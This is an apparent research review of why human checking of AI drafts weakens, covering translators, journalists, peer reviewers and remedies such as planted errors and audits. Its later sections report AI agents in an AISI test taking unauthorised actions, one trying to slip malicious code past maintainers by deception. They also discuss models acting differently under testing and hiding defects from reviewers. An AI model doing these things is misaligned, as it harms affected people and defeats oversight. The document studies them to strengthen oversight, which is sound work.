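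With invented rates, a translator who produces 400 words an hour at 10 cents a word earns $40 an hour. Post-editing 664 words of machine translation an hour at 5 cents a word earns $33.20. To earn $40 again, the translator has to post-edit 800 words an hour, which cuts the time for a 20-word sentence from 108 seconds to 90. An easy way to save those 18 seconds is to compare less of the draft with the original.

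A standard discount also doesn't reflect how much the time saved varies. Post-editing was 130% faster from English to French but 7% slower from English to Swedish. From English to Polish it looked 18% faster on average, but in 89% of jobs it was 4% slower. Some agencies base pay on edit distance instead. Terribile found that edit distance did not correlate strongly with speed, and warns that paying by it may encourage translators to make needless changes.

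The same records cover revision, in which a second linguist checks the first one's work. Revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited texts than on human translations, although revision is supposed to be much the same for both. Terribile suggests that some revisers may regard post-editing as inferior work and check it less carefully. The post-edited texts may also have been simpler or cleaner. The records don't include a count of missed errors, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

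Translators' pay seems to be under pressure. In a survey by GTS Translation, a translation company, only 14% of respondents thought post-editing had not affected prices. About half refused to discount it, arguing that it can take as long as ordinary translation. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Respondents generally reported a shift towards post-editing, and many had clients who insisted on AI tools. Of 197 who answered, 29% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI.

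Of the 48 respondents who could supervise student placements, nearly half had become less willing or unwilling to do so. That could leave fewer people able to check machine drafts later, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. But only 18% of the association's members started the survey, and it covered attitudes and working conditions, not how closely translators compare a draft with its source. A link between falling rates and less careful checking is plausible, but these surveys didn't measure it.

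### Serious errors that professionals miss

Two experiments planted errors in machine translations and gave them to professionals. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 translators correct medical abstracts and social media posts in Italian or Dutch, with 13 serious errors among them. Some translators worked on plain text, while others saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The six without highlights corrected 44% of the planted errors, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of error:

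| Planted error | Share of unaided translators who corrected it |
|---|---|
| Added content that was not in the original | 100% |
| Wrong number | 67% |
| Verb given the opposite meaning | 67% |
| Negation removed | 50% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% |
| Wrong acronym (four cases) | 0–17% |

Translators can spot a wrong acronym only by checking the original, so these results suggest that they did not compare every detail with it.

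In the second experiment, reported in *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave eight translators 200-word texts with two serious errors in each. Without highlights, the translators corrected 62.5% of the errors. Sarti and colleagues' translators corrected a similar share, 61%, when acronym errors are excluded.

Highlights raised the rate to 60–63% in the first experiment and 84–91% in the second. The second result probably overstates how well real tools would work, because the researchers added highlights by hand wherever the software had missed a planted error. In the first experiment, translators in one group with highlights corrected a wrong acronym more than half the time even though it wasn't highlighted, while nobody in the unaided group corrected it. With six people in each group, some of the improvement may be due to differences between the translators. Most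 translators in both studies thought the highlights had not helped them find errors.

These results suggest that deadlines alone don't explain missed errors. Van Tellingen and colleagues set no time limit and told translators to take breaks, yet the translators missed more than a third of the serious errors. In Sarti and colleagues' study, faster translators did not produce worse work, and the time spent on each passage did not fall much as the job went on. Neither experiment varied the deadline or the hours worked, so they can't show whether the same translators would miss more at the end of a long day.

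In *DivEMT* (2022), Sarti and colleagues logged keystrokes and times while professionals translated from scratch and corrected drafts from two machine translation systems. They report that how much post-editing speeds up the work depends on, among other things, machine quality, the similarity of the two languages and the individual translator. A translator who gets through more words this year than last may therefore be checking less carefully, or may have a better machine or an easier language pair.

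### What journalists check before publication

Newsrooms don't keep comparable logs of checking, so most of the evidence comes from interviews. Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), in *The GenAI Catch-22*, interviewed nine managers and journalists at four large Norwegian news organisations before and after the 2025 parliamentary election. All four required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication. Most of the journalists used AI to help prepare online quizzes that match voters with parties.

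The broadcaster TV2 gave its quiz to a student intern because its experienced political journalists had other work. She asked follow-up questions when an AI answer looked wrong to her, but not consistently when it looked right. By her account, four or five errors ended up in the quiz, which voters completed 918,000 times. She would have preferred to do the work by hand if she had had time.

A colleague, an economics journalist, noticed that one AI-generated question used the phrase "working capital", a loaded term that opponents of Norway's wealth tax use. Checking the facts would not have exposed this. The intern needed a reader who knew the politics of tax and had time to look.

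For his quiz, a journalist at the newspaper Dagbladet asked two AI systems the same questions and looked up the facts when their answers differed. This is a reasonable way to choose what to check, but it misses any error that both systems make. Colleagues also checked the quiz before publication, though he did not know whether they had used AI.

The most experienced quiz maker at the broadcaster NRK largely gave up on the AI tool because correcting it took longer than doing the work himself. By then NRK had added more parties and questions, expecting AI to save time, which left him with "an insane amount of work". NRK did narrow another project, a study of election videos on TikTok, and its AI manager said nobody could go through 10,000 AI-generated fact checks by hand.

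Routine copy may get a lighter check. Dagbladet has a tool that drafts a story from another outlet's report in seconds. The newspaper's AI manager said that reporters must carefully review everything AI produces, but described the usual procedure as "fix it a bit, and post it". He did not say whether reporters reread the original report before posting.

*On Controlled Change* (2025), based on interviews in Dutch newsrooms, gives a more reassuring account of journalists who test AI cautiously and know its limits. Both studies rely largely on what people say about their own work. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) traced errors in short news videos that journalists made with AI, and attributed 11 of 15 major problems to the AI. Both students and professionals had skimmed the AI's text. The count doesn't give an error rate, but the findings suggest that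 professional training did not prevent skimming.

There appears to be no research on book editors or journal copy-editors. The newsroom studies don't measure which passages editors read in full or what they drop in the last hour before publication, so little, if any, of the evidence is more detailed than the intern's account.

### More papers for volunteer reviewers

Academic publishing has much better figures on volume. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24–89%, depending on their field and background.

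Researchers often post papers on arXiv, a public server whose moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in 2026. Because the cap applies per person, total submissions can still rise as more people submit one paper each.

In 2025, arXiv's computer science section began turning away survey and opinion papers unless they had already passed peer review. It gave a sharp rise in submissions as the reason, and AI-assisted writing appears to explain most of that rise. The new rule eased the moderators' workload by leaving journals and conferences to check the papers first.

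Peer reviewers also face a growing number of submissions. *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review*, a news brief by Scott written largely by AI, reports that the machine-learning conference ICML received 23,918 submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,352, roughly double the year before. One reviewer of a prominent accepted paper explained a low confidence score by writing, "I did not check all the proofs carefully". People using AI agents later found an error in one of the paper's proofs.

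This reviewer warned the organisers that part of the check was missing, so the review was not a rubber stamp. The organisers accepted the paper anyway. If the reviewer had skipped the same proofs but reported high confidence, the organisers would have had no warning.

Some reviewers have also let AI read the papers for them. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. An AI review may find real faults, but fewer than three people may have read a paper that has three reviews.

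The backlog can be harder to clear when later work builds on results that nobody has examined. Celik and Al-Hashimi call the outstanding checks "verification debt". Their example is OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, at different stages of verification, while mathematicians were still working through its long Navier–Stokes paper from a month earlier. Software can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as encoded, but a mathematician still has to judge whether that is the statement people cared about.

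### Fabricated references in accepted papers

Fabricated references are the clearest sign of what peer reviewers miss, because reviewers can't reasonably disagree about whether a paper exists. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses GPTZero's scan of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The company found 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, even though three to five reviewers had assessed each paper.

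Fabricated references are a growing problem at other conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained a fabricated reference, half of them from the most recent event. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found fabricated references in 2.3% of papers at the 2026 SIGCSE conference.

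Estimates of how many papers contain fabricated references depend heavily on the method. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a rate of about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and a security conference in 2025, counting only papers with at least two likely fabrications. That is several times GPTZero's rate for NeurIPS, despite the stricter definition. GPTZero's staff confirmed each case by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* also checked suspicious references manually and found that most were ordinary mistakes or valid variants, so a count that relies on software alone could be much too high.

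None of these figures gives the reviewers' catch rate, because they count only accepted papers and omit any submissions rejected after reviewers spotted fabricated references. The 53 NeurIPS papers would represent a catch rate of 50% if reviewers had stopped another 53, and zero if they had stopped none.

Reviewers also probably shouldn't be the ones checking references. Looking up 50 references at two minutes each takes 100 minutes, so four reviewers would spend nearly seven hours in total repeating a task that software can mostly do. Readers may still assume that an accepted paper's references have been checked.

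### Whether publishing fares worse than law

Conferences rarely punish a reviewer for missing an invented citation, which could make checking weaker in publishing than in law. Comparing sanctioned lawyers with anonymous peer reviewers is a poor test of this, because they do different jobs. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for their own work, much as an author does when submitting a paper. A peer reviewer checks other people's work, more like a law clerk who checks filings.

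The available counts don't allow a fair comparison either. The conference studies report how many papers were examined, but not how many authors used AI. The lists of court cases don't even include how many filings there were. A paper also has no opposing lawyer to check its references, so a false one may go unnoticed until someone scans all the conference's papers.

Researchers could run the same citation checker on random samples of court filings and accepted papers, then confirm every suspected fabrication by hand. If 1% of one group and 2% of the other contained fabrications, they would need about 2,300 documents of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for how many references each document contains and whether its author used AI. The comparison would cover only invented sources, not misread holdings or flawed proofs.

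## Whether changing the review process restores scrutiny

A firm whose reviewers miss too many errors can change the review process instead of telling reviewers to try harder. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty changes in six groups: making reviewers think before they approve, deciding what needs approval, monitoring reviewers, training them, scheduling their work, and giving the job to people who don't gain from approving. They recommend using several together. They didn't test any of the changes, but other researchers have tested some.

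### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A manager could write down how many shops the retailer should open, and why, before reading the AI's memo, so that the AI's answer doesn't become the manager's starting point.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system they believed was 96% accurate. Its real accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and zero. Half the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their own. The others saw the AI's answer before they listened.

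In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Their first answers were as accurate as in earlier blocks, so they had often dropped a right answer. They had become less confident in their own judgment. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable.

This is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. The 13-point gap is only about 1.75 standard errors, and the two groups did about equally well over all four blocks. The tool in the study also went from mostly right to always wrong in 40 cases, which few office tools would do.

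An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replace it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people who faced these obstacles picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the advice immediately. People without AI picked it 49% of the time, so the obstacles restored less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

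The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so answering first was not clearly better than waiting. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the obstacles made no difference. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice.

When the AI is good, judging a case before seeing its opinion may even make reviewers' decisions worse. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians worked through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, a difference that was not significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better. Among clinicians who followed the instructions, judging first added about a minute and a half to cases that otherwise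 took ten and a half minutes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study, in which three designs meant to force careful thought failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on 373 people's assessments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

In these trials, people who judged first still had to decide whether to trust themselves or the AI, and they often couldn't tell which was right. The first answer might be more useful to someone else. If the manager's notes and the AI's memo disagree about the shops, the firm could ask a second person to check that point. It may also be better not to show the AI the manager's notes, because in Everett and colleagues' transcripts, the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to borrow from what clinicians had written.

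The time required depends on what the manager has to judge. Listing the main risks of opening shops abroad might take ten minutes and could expose an omission. Working out ten facts independently would mean doing the research again.

### Planting errors

Most airports already plant fake threats among real bags using threat image projection, a system that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's luggage. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe the messages that screeners receive when they find a planted item, miss one, or raise an alarm when the system has planted nothing. Airports use the results to monitor screeners, and those who score too low have to retrain.

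The planted images have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the other items in the tray. This made little difference overall. Screeners at the airport they studied missed about 12% of planted threats, and the researchers estimate that fixing the badly aligned images would raise the detection rate by only about one percentage point. They didn't compare screeners who worked with planted threats to screeners who worked without them.

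In the laboratory experiments reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for letters that rarely appeared. When the researchers added displays that always contained a target, students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary displays, up from 68.0%, without raising more false alarms. The benefit seems to have come from making targets feel common, not from feedback alone. But when the added displays all contained the same target letter, students got no better at finding the other target letter.

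A manager who keeps finding errors planted in rent figures may therefore look harder at figures and still overlook a missing import duty. Gan and Gan make a similar point about measurement, which is that planted errors provide no information about the kinds of error nobody planted.

No published trial appears to have tested whether planting errors makes people review AI drafts better. The experiments with doctors and translators described earlier used planted errors to measure reviewers' performance, not to keep them alert.

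Planting errors could also make reviewers check too much. Suppose the AI errs in 2% of drafts and the firm plants enough errors to raise the total to 10%. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who treats them all as real would check each draft for 12.3 minutes instead of 4.3. The extra eight minutes would catch some of the AI's own errors, but save only about four minutes per draft on average. If a missed error wasted a hundred hours instead of ten, they would save about 41 minutes. The firm also has to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed before it sends the memo to the client.

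Simpler ways of making people search thoroughly have a poor record. The paper on planted letters lists several that failed to solve the problem of rare targets, including showing searchers which areas they hadn't looked at and making them wait before answering. A rule that managers must keep each memo open for ten minutes might be just as ineffective.

### Rotation, roles and rewards

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating code reviewers so that nobody handles too much AI-written work, and auditing long runs of approvals, but they tested neither. Their data suggest that moving reviewers from one AI agent to another would achieve little. Among people who had reviewed code from at least two agents, approval rates rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for each of the three agents with enough data, although the samples were small.

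Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would also keep their skills in use. The firm would lose some of the time AI saves, and a manager who is new to a client may miss errors the previous manager would have recognised. Scheduled breaks have better support, since a half-hour break restored the attention of Mackworth's participants.

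Audits of long approval runs work best when the AI is unreliable. If it errs in 10% of drafts and the manager catches 92% of those errors, any given 30 drafts in a row have only about a 6% chance of all being approved. If it errs in 2% and the manager catches 58%, the right rate in Lijo's example, even 100 in a row have a 31% chance. Auditors would then spend much of their time investigating people who were doing nothing wrong.

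Mitchell and colleagues also want firms to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and to choose reviewers who don't benefit when a draft passes. At the advisory firm, someone other than the manager who promised the memo by five o'clock would approve it, which would take a second person's time.

Evidence on rewarding careful work is mixed. Beck and colleagues' bonus for accuracy did not reliably help. Marcoccia and colleagues found that incentives led people with AI advice to answer more questions correctly, because they overrode the advice more often. But all the advice in their experiments was wrong, so the results don't show whether incentives would also lead reviewers to reject good advice.

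### Making errors easier to find

A reviewer can check a rent figure faster if the link opens at the right line of the source. In Lijo's model, halving the time needed to find errors halves the number that reviewers miss. It also reduces the total expected loss per draft, which is measured in minutes and includes the harm from missed errors. If the AI erred in 10% of drafts, the best checking time would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the total expected loss from 18.3 minutes to 11.4.

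Lijo has not tested this prediction, but the experiment on creditors' court papers fits it, since people with an AI tool checked most requirements faster and more accurately. Highlighting possible errors in translations has also mostly helped, though less consistently. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task. An explanation as hard to follow as the original problem is therefore unlikely to help.

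AI tools can also show their assumptions. According to *AI Watchdog*, people were better able to verify a data analysis when the AI broke it into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. If the retailer's memo listed "customers abroad will pay the same prices" as an assumption, the manager would not have to discover it, though the list could still leave out the most important one.

Showing reviewers what changed helps when a draft goes through several versions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work, then show the reviewer all the changes together. Deloitte's staff used AI to complete citations after finishing their review for the Australian government. A comparison with the previous version would have shown which citations were new, although someone would still have had to look them up.

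### Asking for fewer approvals

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make people less safe. It compares two hypothetical security systems for an AI agent. One requests approval five times, and the reviewer considers each request carefully. The other requests approval hundreds of times, and by the 300th request the tired reviewer approves a malicious action without reading it. The paper concludes that the safest policy is to send people only some of the agent's actions for approval.

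Developers have begun to sort approvals by how much thought they need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which asks for a simple confirmation of straightforward actions but hands control to a person when the details may need changing. The paper also lists flagging irreversible actions as one way to improve on simple approve-or-reject requests.

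The advisory firm could do the same with its memos. In the table, a manager has an hour to review 24 memos, a tenth of them defective, and finding an error takes 5 minutes on average. Missing an error loses ten hours if the memo is one of the six high-stakes ones and half an hour otherwise.

| | Equal time for all 24 | All the time on the six high-stakes memos |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per reviewed memo | 2.5 | 10 |
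| Expected escaped errors | 1.46 | 1.88 |
| Expected escaped errors in high-stakes memos | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Expected time lost to escaped errors | 251 minutes | 103 minutes |

More errors escape when the manager ignores the routine memos, but together they do less than half as much harm. This reduction depends on sorting the memos correctly. If the firm mistakes one high-stakes memo for a routine one, the expected loss rises from 103 minutes to 152. The client also needs to know that nobody reviewed the routine memos, or the approval becomes a rubber stamp.

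Evidence for reducing each reviewer's workload is mostly indirect. For example, the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment was lower after many requests, and in the FAA's experiment, men who watched fewer aircraft performed more steadily. The advisory firm could also limit how many memos it accepts, much as arXiv limits submissions per person, but it would lose the fees from the memos it turned away.

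### Letting machines review

Amazon's security leadership wants to rely less on human approvals. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

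His alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, automated guardrails limit what it can do, and a log records whom it acted for. That person remains responsible for the result even if nobody approved each step. The quoted remarks offer experience and analogy rather than measurements. Hembree also notes that Amazon sells AI agent services, which customers can expand more easily without human approvals. The proposal suits agents better than memos, because a permission setting that stops an agent from deleting a database can't keep a wrong rent figure out of a memo.

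For documents, a second AI model can do some of the checking, although GPT-5 missed about half of the wrong page numbers in Liu and colleagues' tests on legal briefs. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten research papers. AI models found the first set too easily for it to be a useful test, and making harder errors required deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The test didn't count false alarms, which someone has to investigate.

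An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the draft. If a confusing table leads one model to mistake last year's rent for this year's, another model may misread it too. Tests with planted errors can't show how often this happens, because the errors don't come from the drafting model. According to the peer-review paper, even several models together may miss some kinds of error. A firm could measure the overlap by collecting errors that people found in real AI drafts and counting how many a second model catches.

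Even a good AI reviewer may not reduce the number of errors that reach clients. Suppose it catches nine in ten errors, cutting the share of defective drafts the manager receives from 10% to 1%. In Lijo's example, the manager should then check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 0.85% of drafts would still go out with an error, no fewer than without the AI. If the manager kept checking for 12.3 minutes, that share would fall to about 0.08%, provided that the remaining errors were no harder to find. They probably would be harder, since the AI had missed them.

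### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they reduce missed errors when people review AI drafts.

| Remedy | Evidence | View of the decline it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Easier checking | Mostly positive experiments on document review | None in particular, since it helps whenever checking takes too long |
| Machine review | Finds many planted errors, but overlap with the drafter's mistakes is uncertain | Review decays, or AI is good enough to need less human checking |
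| Planted errors | Help students find rare letters, with no known trial on AI drafts | Review decays because errors are rare |
| Fewer approvals | Calculations and indirect experiments | Review decays under volume, and low-stakes work needs less checking |
| Rewards and separate roles | Mixed results for rewards, and only a proposal for separate roles | Accountability keeps review real |
| Judging first | Several trials, with conflicting results | Review decays because people defer to the AI |
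| Rotation and audits of approval runs | Proposals that Yu and colleagues did not test | Review decays through habituation |

Judging first ranks low because it failed in some of the trials closest to professional work, even though it has been tested directly in more trials than most of the others.

A remedy can also backfire if a firm mistakes the cause of weak review. Judging first and planted errors both add work, so an overloaded manager would have less time for each memo. Reducing the number of memos would help that manager, but would do little for one who has time to open the sources and doesn't because they trust the AI too much.

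## What this means for overseeing more capable AI

AI agents can now do work that would take a skilled person days. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models had time horizons of up to about 27 hours in November.

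The 27-hour figure is rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could plausibly move METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of growth barely changed. With an error of that size, the true figure could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

The 27-hour tasks also have checkable answers, and models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Developers can train models most easily where a program can verify success, so AI tends to improve fastest on the work that least needs human review.

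### How long a full check takes

Lijo reports that on part of GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a finished one, or 27% as long. At that ratio, a 27-hour task would take more than seven hours to review.

If people review every output this thoroughly, AI can't make the work more than 3.7 times faster, however quickly it writes. GPT-5, an older model, needed about 4.5 minutes per task, so keeping up with one copy would have taken 24 reviewers working at once.

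Long tasks are also harder to check than a memo with ten sources. Reid and colleagues note that early errors in a long plan compound over every later step, and that there is often no correct plan to compare it with. Suppose an agent does 27 hours' worth of work on a sales forecast for the retailer, and in the first hour drops the Christmas season as an outlier. Every later figure may be consistent with that choice. A reviewer who reads only the finished forecast will have trouble finding the error, so the reviewer also needs a record of the agent's decisions.

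### The checking model on long and dangerous work

For the memo, Lijo's break-even error rate was 0.85%, which is the 5 minutes needed to find a defect divided by the net loss of 590 minutes. If finding a defect took an hour and the loss stayed the same, the rate would be 60/590, or about 10%. A reviewer who only wanted to save time would then approve everything unread, even if one output in ten was wrong.

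The table applies the model to four cases. The third assumes that finding, repairing and missing a defect all take twelve times as long as in the memo.

| | Time to find a defect | Loss from an escaped error | Break-even error rate | Best checking time if 10% are defective | Error-free audits needed to stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | 5 minutes | 10 hours | 0.85% | 12 minutes | 352 |
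| Long task, same loss | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10.2% | None | 28 |
| Long task, larger loss | 1 hour | 120 hours | 0.85% | 2 hours 28 minutes | 352 |
| Long task, very large loss | 1 hour | 10,000 hours | 0.01% | 6 hours 54 minutes | About 30,000 |

Whether longer work justifies less checking therefore depends on whether the harm from errors grows as they get harder to find. It often does, because people rely more on a week's work than on a memo. But a reviewer who bears little of the loss is closer to the second row, however much everyone else is harmed.

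Even in the second row, the reviewer should check work that is at the limit of what a model can do. If half the outputs are defective, the best check takes about 96 minutes and catches 80% of the defects, so one output in ten still goes out defective.

The last row shows how hard it is to justify leaving dangerous work unchecked. At seven hours each, 30,000 audits would take one person more than a century of full-time work. Even a model with an error rate half the 0.01% limit would have only about a 22% chance of passing them all. The firm would also have to repeat the audits for each new kind of task, and probably for each new model. When errors could kill people, the loss probably shouldn't be measured in hours.

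### Errors that come together or look right

The audit numbers assume that errors are independent, and this assumption matters a lot in Lijo's own experiment. The AI drafter made no errors in 140 briefs, which would put its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence if each brief were an independent test. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings. If briefs from the same set tended to succeed or fail together, they might amount to little more than 20 independent tests, which would only show that the rate is below about 14%.

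Copies of one model can also all make the same mistake. Suppose a model errs once in 10,000 outputs on average, but all its errors occur after a certain tax rule changes. Thousands of audits before the change would find no errors, and afterwards hundreds of clients could receive the same bad advice in a week. A firm can recover from occasional errors much more easily than from the same number at once.

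The model also assumes that defects are not deliberately hidden. In the last row of the table, a check of 6 hours 54 minutes catches 99.9% of defects. If concealment made them ten times harder to find, the same check would catch only half. Applied mechanically, the formula would then raise the break-even rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, because checking had become less productive. This is a bad rule for deliberate deception because it calls for less checking when defects are better hidden.

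### A malicious contribution in July 2026

There is now some real-world evidence for this concern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive people into approving it. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

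AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often such incidents would happen in ordinary use. AISI found no real-world harm from the incident.

This case strongly supports human review, because the agent had a persuasive story and the maintainer who examined its work still stopped it. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, concludes that approvers need information that doesn't come from the agent. The maintainer could inspect the code itself, but a manager who sees only an agent's summary of a week's work has no independent way to check it.

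One success doesn't show how often reviewers catch such attempts, though. A reviewer who stops only half of them would have had an even chance of stopping this one. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow and "resting on human vigilance", with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The incident also makes audits harder to rely on. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, a clean audit provides less evidence about how it behaves in ordinary work.

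### What the law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

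Neither duty specifies how closely a person must check, how many outputs they may review or what share of errors they must catch. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the duty doesn't specify how much. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that Article 14 presumes that reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve.

Article 14 sets only one numerical requirement, for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%, but they catch fewer if both tend to miss the same ones.

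These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late, and by October only one, on quality management, had appeared. Under the Act, a system that meets the standards is presumed to comply with the matching requirements, so a later standard could still introduce a test of whether overseers find errors. Many long tasks, including the retailer's sales forecast, would probably fall outside the high-risk rules anyway.

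Data protection law focuses on the decision rather than the system. The EU restricts significant decisions about people made without meaningful human participation, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects this rule to an €825 million fine on Uber. The UK replaced its general ban with more permissive safeguards in February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

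Human involvement has to be genuine to count, so a manager's rejection at a glance of job applications marked red would not qualify. According to legal commentary published by Chambers, the involvement must also come before the decision takes effect. But a person could meet both conditions and still miss most errors, because neither sets a minimum review time or error detection rate.

Employers seem unsure what the UK rules require. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator was also collecting evidence about AI agents for a statutory code. That code would be an obvious place to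 address reviewers' workloads.

### Many agents at once

When several agents work together, a person can check every output and still miss an error. Suppose one agent collects shop rents in the local currency and another, which builds the retailer's budget, treats them as pounds. The list of rents is correct and the budget adds up. Only someone who checks the hand-off between the agents will see the problem.

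Reid and colleagues divide such systems by who has authority over the agents. If one organisation runs them all, it can inspect or stop any of them. If several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each can stop only its own agents. On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents, so an advisory firm could shut down its own and still have to deal with whatever another company's agent had done with the information. Reid and colleagues also warn that messages between agents may drift into forms that people can't understand, which would make even a complete record of little use to a reviewer.

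AI systems already produce more records than people can read. After four incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched past test transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed. A person working full time would have needed about 85 years to review them at one minute each.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, since a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Also, when Claude reviews Claude's own behaviour, the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the model it is reviewing. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that someone has to verify the AI verifier too, or else a person who signs off based on its report is certifying work that nobody has reviewed.

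### Whether to oversee items or systems

Some people conclude that overseers should supervise the system that produces outputs instead of approving each one. Overseers would limit what agents can do, watch for unusual behaviour, examine a sample of the work closely and keep the power to stop the whole system.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is necessary, but that control should depend mainly on gradual deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before using it more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use.

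Checking a random sample of outputs can show whether a system is reliable, but it is a poor way to stop a particular bad output. Suppose agents complete 200 long tasks a month, and a reviewer has time to check 20 and catches every defect in them. If 20 of the 200 are defective, the reviewer has about an 89% chance of finding at least one and learning that something is wrong, but on average 18 defective outputs still go out. If just one of the 200 would be disastrous, the reviewer has only a 10% chance of seeing it.

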